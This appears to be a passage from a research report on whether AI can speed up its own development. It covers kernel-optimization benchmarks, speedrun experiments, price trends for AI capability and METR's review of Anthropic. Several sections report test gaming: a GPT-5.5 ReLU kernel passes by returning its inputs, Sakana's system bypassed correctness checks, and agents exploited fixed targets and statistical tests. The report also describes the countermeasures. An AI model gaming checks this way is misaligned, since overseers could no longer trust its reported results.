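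*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the usual method. A programmer supplies a working program, instructions and an evaluator (code that scores new versions). A language model reads some earlier versions and proposes changes. The system compiles each new program, checks its output and times it, then adds the best correct programs to a database that supplies the earlier versions for the next round. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system, also takes into account how programs differ in features such as length and complexity, because a search that kept only the fastest program could get stuck on small variations of it.

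### KernelBench

In *KernelBench*, Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave language models 250 programs written in PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, and asked for faster versions. One hundred programs contain a single operation, another hundred contain a short sequence of operations, and 50 are complete networks. The scorer compares the outputs of the old and new programs on five random inputs, then times both.

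In February 2025 the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than 20 per cent of the tasks. When models could see compiler errors and timings and try again, the best score on short sequences rose from 36 to 72 per cent. But DeepSeek-V3 wrote no correct kernel for 34 variants of convolution, an operation common in image models, even with 100 attempts at each. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that a lack of examples explains many of the incorrect kernels, since CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its chips, makes up only 0.073 per cent of a popular collection of code. A search can't select a correct program if the model never writes one, so missing data can also hold back work on efficiency.

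Newer models write correct kernels for nearly all the tasks, but the kernels' measured speed depends on the comparison. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, tested seven leading models. Under the usual rules, kernels from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ran 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average. But those rules leave out a standard feature of Nvidia's chips that multiplies matrices much faster at slightly lower precision and can be turned on with one line of code. With this feature and stricter tests of correctness, GPT-5.5's average fell to 0.88, so its kernels took about 14 per cent longer than PyTorch. No model's kernels matched PyTorch's speed on average at any level of difficulty.

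An engineer would get more out of these kernels than the average suggests, because they could keep the old kernel wherever the new one was slower. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on about 53 per cent of the tasks. Each model also had only five independent attempts and received no feedback, although Ouyang and colleagues had found that feedback helps a great deal.

Twenty-eight per cent of GPT-5.5's correct kernels increased peak memory use. That leaves less room for users' stored context, so even a faster kernel could make each token more expensive.

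### Passing the test without doing the work

One of GPT-5.5's kernels appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch. Its task was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. All the test inputs were between zero and one, so the kernel could pass by returning them unchanged, which it did whenever the input had the shape used in the test. Even in a geometric mean, which reduces the effect of extreme values, one such result among 100 tasks raises the average by about 6 per cent.

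The best-known earlier case is the AI CUDA Engineer from the Japanese company Sakana AI. The company announced very large speedups in 2025, then admitted that its system had bypassed the correctness checks.

To catch such shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues run each kernel on the original inputs and on three altered sets, made by tripling the numbers, dividing them by 100 or reversing their signs. A kernel that fails on any set counts as wrong. This check lowered GPT-5.5's average on single operations from 1.37 to 1.17 even before they corrected the baseline. *The FM Agent* (2025) tightened other parts of the test, cutting the permitted numerical error from 0.01 to 0.0001 and timing each kernel 128 times instead of 10, after 32 warm-up runs instead of one.

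These flaws would do more harm in training than in a benchmark, because reinforcement learning with KernelBench's original scorer would reward the ReLU trick far more than any legitimate kernel.

### From one kernel to a whole training run

Code in daily use at a company is a harder test, because engineers have already tuned it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system made an important matrix-multiplication kernel 23 per cent faster, which shortened the training of Gemini, Google's language model, by 1 per cent. The 23 per cent is an average, measured against rules that experts had designed, according to *Google's AlphaEvolve uses LLMs and evolutionary code to solve complex math*.

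The two percentages reveal how much of the training time the kernel took:

saving on the whole run = kernel's share of the time × saving on the kernel

A kernel that does 23 per cent more work per second finishes the same work in 19 per cent less time (1 − 1/1.23). Since this shortened the whole run by 1 per cent, the kernel originally took up about 5 per cent of the run (0.01/0.19). In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, DeepMind's Alexander Novikov describes the gain as 23 per cent of the running time. If he meant that the kernel now takes 23 per cent less time, its share was about 4 per cent. The 1 per cent is presumably rounded, so the true share could be from 2 to 8 per cent.

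Even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would have shortened the run by only about 5 per cent, for the same reason that free inference has a limited effect when inference is one of several costs added together. To shorten the run by 19 per cent, AlphaEvolve would have had to speed up every part of it as much as it sped up this kernel.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this is a case of a model reducing the compute needed to train its successors, but the effect is small. By Cunningham and colleagues' slope, a 1 per cent saving in training compute corresponds to about 0.065 ECI points, so Google would need about 15 such savings to match the one-point gain from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

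AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a kernel for the part of a model that processes context, by up to 32.5 per cent. Google DeepMind does not say how much of the time needed to serve a model this kernel takes. If it took a fifth, the largest speedup would cut the total time by about 5 per cent.

AlphaEvolve found a better rule for scheduling jobs across machines that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google had been using the rule for more than a year when Google DeepMind announced it.

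The labour saved may matter more than any of these percentages. Google DeepMind says that optimizing a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. A company can therefore tune hundreds of minor kernels that were never worth an engineer's time.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report on the system's first year, describes larger gains outside Google. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models, and the software company Schrödinger made both training and inference about four times as fast for models that predict the forces between atoms. Within Google, AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what to keep in fast memory, which had previously taken people months. The companies reported these results themselves and gave no details of the original code. The customers' programs had probably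 been tuned less than Gemini's, which would explain why they improved more.

### Repeating what people have already found

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model with 124 million weights as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. A run ends when the model's prediction error on unseen text falls to a fixed target. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The code for every record is public, so researchers can give an AI system the code from any record and compare its changes with the ones people made next.

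Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, did this for 19 of the early records. They gave an agent the code for one record and measured how much of the improvement in the next record it could reproduce:

share recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − next record's time)

If people cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reached 9.5, it recovered 25 per cent.

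Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20 per cent on average. OpenAI's o3-mini recovered about 46 per cent when given pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-ordinary language), a description and a short paper explaining the next record. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in implementing an idea the agent had already been given.

The gains also did not build on each other, as they would have to for self-improvement. When o3-mini continued from its own code instead of the human record, it recovered about 60 per cent of the first improvement, 20 per cent of the second and none of the third.

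Looking things up may not always replace knowledge in the weights. One record depended on FlexAttention, a PyTorch feature that probably came out too late for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to have learned about it. When Zhao and colleagues added its documentation to the prompt, both models did slightly worse. Retrieval worked well for questions about stories, but using an unfamiliar tool in a complicated program is harder.

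Models have since improved a great deal. Anthropic cites a different benchmark, on which AI systems reproduced results about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later.

### Anthropic's training-code task

Progress looks much faster on Anthropic's own test, in which Claude speeds up code that trains a small AI model. Claude's average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic runs the same test each time, so the results are fairly good evidence that the models improved, unless the newer ones trained on similar tasks.

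The size of the speedup depends on the starting program. A 52-fold speedup removes 98 per cent of the running time, so almost all of that time was avoidable. Gemini's kernels could not have had that much avoidable running time. Even perfect use of its chips would make V4-Pro only 17 times as fast. The task behind the 52-fold speedup also runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips, according to *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026 by the AI company Prime Intellect.

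The skilled human's speedup of 4 times came from only four to eight hours of work, so it isn't a limit either. Over almost two years, people made NanoGPT training 31 times as fast. Claude is clearly faster than a person at the start of such a task, but the published comparison doesn't show who would be ahead after a month.

### Starting from a tuned program

In July, METR (2026) tested how well AI models could improve the speedrun after the easy gains had been made. Each of six models started from the 78th record, which trains a model in about 86 seconds, and could spend up to $10,000 on inference and chips over five days. To compare them with people, METR interviewed two leading contributors and had Claude estimate the work behind each record. It concluded that people need about 16 hours for each further 1 per cent improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

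Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 per cent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have gained about 4 per cent. The agents did better than people on small budgets, up to about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. The expenditure horizon is METR's term for the budget at which people catch up with an agent.

The horizon is sensitive to the estimate of how much money people need for each 1 per cent, which is weak. If they need only $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. METR also tested only agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either could alone.

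The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress but had only found lucky runs. Training time varies slightly from run to run, and an agent that tries many versions will tend to pick one that happened to finish early. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions. If all were equally fast and random variation had a standard deviation of 0.3 per cent, the best would still look about 0.9 per cent faster than the average. METR therefore reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times.

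Some of the real gains were of little use. Both models exploited the fixed target, for example by stopping as soon as the error reached it. The contest's maintainer would have rejected such changes as brittle. The changes he would have accepted made up about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, or gains of about 0.9 and 0.5 per cent. He described most of the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but liked GPT-5.5's new method for loading data, which the model found by examining how long each training step took.

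Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, so even free inference would have cut that cost by only 10 to 30 per cent. METR thinks its agents used their chips wastefully, because they had 32 available at all times. The human contributors mostly tested ideas on a single chip, and one of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

The table lists these results with the earlier ones. The results come from different models and tests, but the gains tend to be smaller when the starting code is better.

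| Starting code | AI system's result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's small training program | 52 times as fast | 4 times in four to eight hours |
| Schrödinger's models of atomic forces | About 4 times as fast | None published |
| Klarna's Transformer | Twice the training speed | None published |
| Gemini's matrix kernel | 23% faster | Experts designed the starting rules |
| PyTorch with its fast mode on | 12% slower on average, faster on about half the tasks | Experts wrote the underlying kernels |
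| NanoGPT record 78 | 1 to 1.5% faster | About 4% for the same money |

### Days of experiments on one optimizer

Prime Intellect used another version of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of time. The agents mainly changed the optimizer, the rule that turns prediction errors into changes to the weights. Using fewer steps doesn't always save time, because a more elaborate optimizer can make each step slower.

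In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time. Together, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 chip-hours.

By August the human record stood at 2,600 steps, though the organizers had not yet accepted it. Prime Intellect then gave 18 models a basic version that needed 3,290 steps. The models had no internet access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reduced this to 2,726 steps in 8.7 days, closing 82 per cent of the gap to the human record. Claude Opus 5 closed 54 per cent of the gap, Opus 4.8 closed 39 per cent and GPT-5.5 closed 8 per cent.

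These figures favour the strongest models, because Prime Intellect let the most promising runs continue for longer. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed 41 per cent of the gap, Opus 5 had closed 36 per cent and Opus 4.8 had closed 16 per cent. Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps at that point, or about 8 per cent of the gap. Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 could therefore be chance, but both models' leads over Opus 4.8 probably are not.

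An entry counted only if its average error over eight runs was below the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries, and the agents could not choose the random starting points. Prime Intellect added these rules because models in earlier experiments had abused the statistical test.

Most models found similar ideas, but the better ones were more skilled at experimenting. They repeated borderline tests, retried rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed, and removed changes that no longer helped. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. xAI's Grok 4.5 twice discarded a good idea because of bugs in its own code. The better models' habits are part of research taste, so the results support Ryan Greenblatt's view that models are getting better at it. The results don't show whether this skill extends to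 questions without a score.

Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs. Its agents were also catching up with a record people had already set, whereas METR's agents started near the state of the art. An agent can catch up by combining published ideas it learned in training. Prime Intellect cites another test, by the company Intology, in which agents recovered less than 10 per cent of five months of human progress on the speedrun.

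### Tuning and new designs

The lack of new methods would matter less if existing ones were enough, and results from human contestants suggest that existing methods can provide most of the speedup. In April, METR (2026) sorted the 77 speedrun records by the origin of their main idea. Ideas taken directly from papers or software made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas contributed another factor of 3, and ideas invented for the contest contributed a factor of 1.6. However, a third of the records since January 2025 used invented ideas, compared with one of the first 20, so contestants seem to have turned to invention as fewer ready-made ideas remained.

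Four of the 77 records credit an AI system together with a person. METR rated none of their ideas as deep, but the same was true of most recent human contributions. One AI system noticed that the program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

Testing a new design can cost far more than testing a change to existing code. One run of the 78th record uses about 0.19 chip-hours, or about 50 cents at the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier. At that price, an agent can afford thousands of failures. METR points out that a laboratory may have to spend millions of dollars on computing to learn how a pretraining method performs in a leading model. At $1 million per test, the 10,000 runs in Prime Intellect's May experiment would have cost $10 billion.

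A laboratory can try designs in small models first, but their ranking may change as the models grow. Suppose one design saves 10 per cent of the compute at every scale. Another uses 5 per cent more compute in a tiny run, but its saving improves by five percentage points each time the compute grows tenfold, so it saves 20 per cent after five such increases. An automated search that used only tiny runs would keep the first design and discard the second. Running each idea at 1, 10 and 100 times the smallest budget would reveal the trend, but each test would then use 111 times as much compute.

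*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports experiments on algorithms from 2012 to 2023, which showed that efficiency gains often grow with the scale of training. METR cites two estimates that the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, has fallen by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Cunningham and colleagues, however, assume that algorithmic efficiency for AI in general triples each year. Gains that appear only in large runs could explain part of the difference, and better training data could explain another part, because the speedrun keeps the data fixed.

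But small experiments sometimes produce designs that also work in large models. Muon, an optimizer invented for the third speedrun record, later helped train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two very large Chinese models. A person invented Muon, but an agent could make the same kind of discovery with the same cheap tests. Nobody has published how many of the improvements that agents find in small models still help in large ones.

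Cunningham and colleagues consider that AI might become very good at some kinds of optimization but not at every kind of algorithmic research, which would hold back the whole self-improvement loop. The experiments so far fit that possibility. Agents do best when tests need few resources and the code has had little tuning, and they have not yet shown that they can find better architectures on their own.

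For inference, automation is most useful for improving kernels, scheduling and chip utilization, where a test takes minutes. But these gains are limited, and each success leaves less to improve. Methods with no known limit, such as compressing stored context further or using a smaller model, usually can't be tested without training a model. Faster kernels make that training cheaper, but not nearly enough for an agent to try thousands of full-size designs.

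## Records of prices and efficiency in deployed models

The prices of models that companies sell reflect the combined effect of every improvement, including new chips, better training and smaller models, whereas an agent that tunes code speeds up one program at a time. Several groups have therefore used prices to measure how quickly a fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Their estimates range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, largely because they hold different things fixed.

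### Cheaper tokens and dearer tasks

Epoch AI measured the price of reaching milestones set by older models. One milestone was GPT-3's score of 43.9 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021. By March 2023 GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 68 per cent and cost $2, so the price of reaching the milestone had fallen 30-fold in under 16 months.

Across six benchmarks, the price of reaching a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest drops came in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI is less sure that they will continue. A short record can also produce an extreme yearly rate. A tenfold drop in four months works out at 1,000-fold a year, though few prices would keep falling that fast.

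Token prices don't account for how many tokens a model needs. Suppose a model answers a hard question in 1,000 tokens at $10 per million, so the answer costs one cent. Its successor charges $1 per million but reasons for 100,000 tokens to get a slightly better answer, which costs ten cents. The task now costs ten times as much, even though the price per token has fallen by 90%. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses the same proportions to explain how the best models can cost more to run each year while token prices fall.

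The cost of reaching a given score can also fall while the price per token rises. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 per cent. In December GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Token use fell 8.6-fold but cost fell only about threefold, so each of GPT-5.2's tokens must have cost nearly three times as much.

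### The price of a benchmark run

To avoid this problem, Gundlach and colleagues priced whole benchmark runs. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest prices any provider charged for them. With data from April 2024 to November 2025, they fitted

log(price of the run) = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × years

where the score is on a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent. The coefficient b₂ gives the change in price at a fixed score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was about −1.67, which means that the price fell by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

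This figure covers only models that offered a better score or a lower price than every earlier model, because a buyer who cares about cost would ignore the rest. On competition mathematics, the price fell 11.7-fold a year. The 90 per cent intervals are wide, at 2.4 to 11.5 for science and 5.3 to 25.9 for mathematics. On the software test SWE-bench Verified, the estimated fall was 4.7-fold a year, but the estimate rests on 13 data points and its interval includes a price increase. Gundlach and colleagues summarize the results as a fall of 5 to 10 times a year.

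Prices fell much faster at high levels of ability than at low ones. They fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of science scores, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Part of the progress therefore came from spending more on inference. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of a run constant, science scores improved only about half as fast. Holding cost constant made much less difference in mathematics and software.

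### Thirteenfold a year

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), an Epoch AI report, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by an average of 47 per cent a quarter from 2023, or about 13-fold a year. The method compares different models, reasoning settings and token budgets, so it also captures savings from shorter answers.

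In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Roodman and Bye report that an OpenAI o3 model scored 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. GPT-5.6 Luna reached about the same score in mid-2026 for 0.04 cents a question. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), Tabarrok puts the decline at 725-fold in under 18 months. That is about 80-fold a year, far steeper than the average.

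Roodman and Bye extend the 13-fold rate to the past five years, but the part before 2023 is extrapolated from the later trend and outside research, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*.

The decline in prices may also be slowing. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reports in *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi* that Epoch AI found prices first fell by 66 per cent a quarter, then by 32 per cent a quarter after two years. The first rate compounds to a 75-fold fall a year and the second to less than fivefold. The newspaper does not say whether the two years run from 2023 or from when a model first reaches each score. If they run from 2023, the overall trend has slowed to the bottom of Gundlach and colleagues' range. If they run from the first success, the price of each new ability still falls very quickly at first. The second case would help a laboratory more,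 because it wants its newest abilities for research.

### The price of quality across the market

Statistical agencies often measure inflation by following the price of the same product from month to month. This works badly for AI because companies rarely change a model's price and instead release a better model at a similar price. Suppose a company sells a model for $2 per million tokens, later adds a better one for $2, and never changes either price. An index that follows each model's price would show no change. But if a model as good as the new one would previously have cost $4, the price of that level of ability has halved.

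Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured this with a hedonic index, which estimates how much buyers pay for quality and then removes that effect:

log(price) = constant + β × capability + month effect

Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale estimated from 4,605 benchmark scores, and used month effects to track the price of a token at constant capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59, while prices for the same models fell 7 per cent a year. Other ways of handling measurement error and doubtful benchmarks give central estimates from 29 to 59 per cent a year for the fall at constant capability.

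The index fell in steps. Half of the decline came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task by multiplying each model's price by the tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Two versions of this index rose and one fell, and all three uncertainty intervals include zero. The main difficulty is that the token counts come from a single measurement in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. Zhu has withdrawn a per-task result that appeared in an earlier version of the paper.

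| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens from models that reach a milestone | About three years | 9 to 900 times |
| Roodman | The cheapest way to reach a score | From 2023 | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu | Tokens at a given capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times |
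| Zhu | Tokens from the same model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.1 times |
| Zhu | A completed task at a given capability | Parts of April 2025 to July 2026 | No fall established |

Zhu's 1.7 is so low partly because it describes all models on sale, whereas the other groups look for the best bargains. But even when Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price fell by a factor of just 1.6 to 2.3 a year. The period also lowers the figure, because Zhu's data include the flat months of 2026 and leave out the steep drops before 2025. A price per token also excludes savings like those on FrontierMath, where GPT-5.2 needed far fewer tokens.

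Estimates of price declines can also vary widely with the choice of models. For 56 models sold through the marketplace OpenRouter, the quality-adjusted price fell about sevenfold in 2025. When Zhu gave more weight to the models that customers used most, the estimated fall was more than 20-fold.

Some of the apparent savings may come from flawed tests. Zhu could check nine of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models, and six of them behaved differently for models from different years, as would be expected if newer models had seen the questions in training. Leaving out the six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the estimated price decline by a third to more than a half, depending on the method. The other series also rely on benchmark scores, so leaked questions could make their declines look too steep.

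For a laboratory that runs AI researchers, the most relevant measure is the lowest cost of finishing a task of a given difficulty. Roodman and Gundlach et al. come closest to measuring this, but their tasks are exam questions and short problems, whereas a research project may need months of context and many failed attempts.

### Where the savings came from

Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate the causes of the decline in prices. Anyone with suitable chips can sell access to these models, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. If prices fall faster when closed models are included, shrinking profit margins may explain the difference. To account for cheaper chips, they used an earlier estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30 per cent a year, and they attribute the rest of the decline to algorithms.

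The factors in each column multiply to the total. The last factor is the fall for all models divided by the fall for open models.

| Cause | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| Thinner margins and other differences | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Total yearly fall | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |

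Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023. Using this newer figure would lower both algorithmic factors only slightly, to about 3.1.

The figure for margins is less reliable because closed models may have improved faster than open ones for technical reasons, which the method would attribute to competition. The algorithmic factor also depends on counting only the models with the lowest price for their score. Among all open models, the price of a given science score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year before adjusting for cheaper chips, and the uncertainty interval includes a price increase.

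Gundlach and colleagues count better training data, small models that learn from large ones, mixtures of experts, and faster software for serving a model all as "algorithms". Their separate effects cannot be measured from prices. The density trend among open models implies that the size needed for a given score falls 12-fold a year, which suggests that smaller models contribute a great deal. But that is more than the whole algorithmic factor of about 3, so either benchmarks exaggerate the abilities of small models or longer answers used up much of the saving.

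A self-improving laboratory with a fixed set of chips would benefit from only part of the decline in prices. Cheaper chips and lower supplier profit margins can reduce prices, but neither would let the laboratory run more AI researchers on the chips it already has. On these estimates, at the past rate of progress, it could run about three times as many researchers of the same ability each year, rather than 5 to 13 times as many.

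### Does the cost of long reasoning persist?

The philosopher Toby Ord sees the cost of inference as a growing burden on AI progress. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but it pays for inference every time someone uses the model. If training costs $100 million and the model completes a billion tasks, training adds ten cents to each. If each task also needs $5 of inference, adding customers doesn't reduce that $5.

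Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, so a developer has to pay for more inference to get the benefit. He also argues that reinforcement learning yields little improvement for the compute it uses. In charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model, 100 times as much inference raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. The gain from training was roughly half as large, so matching the gain from inference would take about four tenfold increases in training compute instead of two, or 10,000 times as much.

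Epoch AI accepted in February 2026 that hard new tasks often need long outputs, which can be expensive at first, but its main objection was that the cost doesn't stay high. Developers can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's reasoning, or teach a model to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Software and chips also improve. The FrontierMath saving of about threefold in eight months is roughly fivefold a year, the lower end of Epoch AI's rough estimate of 5 to 10 times a year.

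At the upper end of that range, a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. At the lower end, it would still cost $2,000 after two years. Epoch AI warns that the decline may slow, because very small models may never become good general agents. Models trained to imitate larger ones also tend to be more brittle, and their benchmark scores tend to overstate their ability.

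Epoch AI also doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI's charts have no numbers on the compute axis, and Ord read the slopes from a few points. Better methods can also change the slope. In a comparison at a much smaller scale, scores improved more than twice as steeply with one reinforcement learning method as with another.

Ord is right about the first use of a new ability, and Epoch AI is right about later uses. A self-improving laboratory can give routine work to cheap models with last year's abilities, but it pays the full price when the next improvement requires an ability that only the newest model has.

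Later work by Redwood Research narrows the disagreement. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a model may use more inference because it needs more for the same task, or because it is doing a larger task. Only the first makes AI labour less competitive, because a person also charges more for a month's work than for an hour's.

Redwood Research measured how long a task AI can complete on a budget of between 1/4 and 1/32 of what a person would cost. It estimated the chance that a model completes a task of a given length, then multiplied this by the chance that a completed task stays within budget. If a model completes 70 per cent of four-hour tasks and stays within budget on 80 per cent of those, the result is 56 per cent, so the model counts as able to do four-hour tasks within budget. The length of task that AI could complete within budget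 doubled about every three months, even when the budget was tight.

This is good evidence that expensive reasoning has not driven most recent progress on tasks of this kind. It is weaker evidence about AI research, which also needs experiments that a reasoning budget doesn't cover.

### How fast training improves

Better training also makes inference cheaper when it lets a smaller model match the ability of a larger one. Estimates of how quickly training improves vary as much as the price series do.

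Cunningham and colleagues suggest a simple measure, the training time needed to reach GPT-2's prediction error. It fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. METR cites two estimates for GPT-2 that count computation instead, and these are only 1.6-fold and 1.7-fold a year. The remaining factor of about 1.5 a year is close to the yearly improvement in chips, so faster chips may explain part of the 700-fold fall. Cunningham and colleagues use a rate of about threefold a year in their calibration, slightly higher than any of these.

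Other published estimates are about 6, 10 and 16 to 60 times a year. Part of the difference comes from what counts as progress. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and better-chosen data all count when the goal is to match a model's benchmark scores, but a measure of prediction error leaves out most of what happens after pretraining. The highest rates describe catching up with a level that another developer reached earlier, which can be done by copying published methods and training on the older model's outputs. The laboratory with the best model has nobody to copy, so these rates probably overstate how fast it can improve.

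Efficiency gains also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), another paper led by Hans Gundlach, estimates that two of the most important advances helped large runs much more than small ones. One was the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The other was the Chinchilla study's rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Developers who kept building the largest models gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while those who kept their models small gained at a rate closer to that of hardware improvement.

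Suppose a new design achieves with C units of compute what the old one achieved with C^1.2. The new design then reduces compute by a factor of C^0.2, which is about 4 for a run of 1,000 units and 16 for a run of a million. Each time the developer uses ten times as much compute, the measured saving grows by a factor of about 1.6, even though the design hasn't changed. A graph of efficiency over the years would show this growth as steady algorithmic progress.

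That part of the progress would stop if the number of chips stayed fixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* adds that limits on compute could also make such advances harder to discover.

### From past prices to future research

Prices can move differently from costs, as they did when DeepSeek raised V4-Pro's price. Zhu's list prices leave out discounts for large customers, and a company may sell below cost to win business. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power would make the best models more expensive, even as better efficiency brings today's abilities to smaller, cheaper models.

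When a laboratory runs inference for itself, it gives up other uses of its chips, such as running experiments or serving customers, rather than paying list prices. If chips become scarcer, the value of those other uses grows even when each token takes less computation. Records of chip-hours per completed task would be much more useful than prices, but laboratories don't publish them.

Mostly human teams achieved the past rate of cost reduction while their numbers, budgets and stocks of chips all grew quickly. Price records do not show whether a large AI workforce with a fixed stock of chips would match that rate, or how much of the past saving came from improvements that have a limit, such as better use of each chip.

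Self-improvement also needs more than falling prices for old abilities. Luna's price of 0.04 cents a question is for an ability that o3 already had in January 2025, and it doesn't show how much it costs to train a model with abilities that no existing model has.

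## What laboratories, outside reviewers and researchers report

A laboratory's internal records can show how much computation it spends on each piece of research, which price records cannot. Anthropic let METR's staff see many of its internal records between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates how much faster the company's progress has become and how much of the change comes from AI, and assesses whether a shortage is likely to stop it.

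METR's review took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It included about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, reproduces METR's list of the data it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in different areas, spending on inference for AI agents, and past gains in algorithms, chip utilization, inference efficiency and data efficiency. Economic modellers have had to guess at most of these numbers. METR worked only from records and conversations, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that it did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

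### Two years of progress in one

METR concludes that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and some of its team disagreed with the conclusion.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

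The result depends partly on models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. The technical report for Claude Haiku 5.5, a released model, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and adding the newest models raised that estimate to 1.9. The newest models also make a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a single jump. Anyone who followed only Anthropic's releases would have seen later and weaker evidence of acceleration.

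The 95 per cent interval is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of models and from the assumed distribution of question difficulty. Other reasonable assumptions about difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit the data about equally well.

| METR's estimate | Acceleration since October 2025 |
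|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
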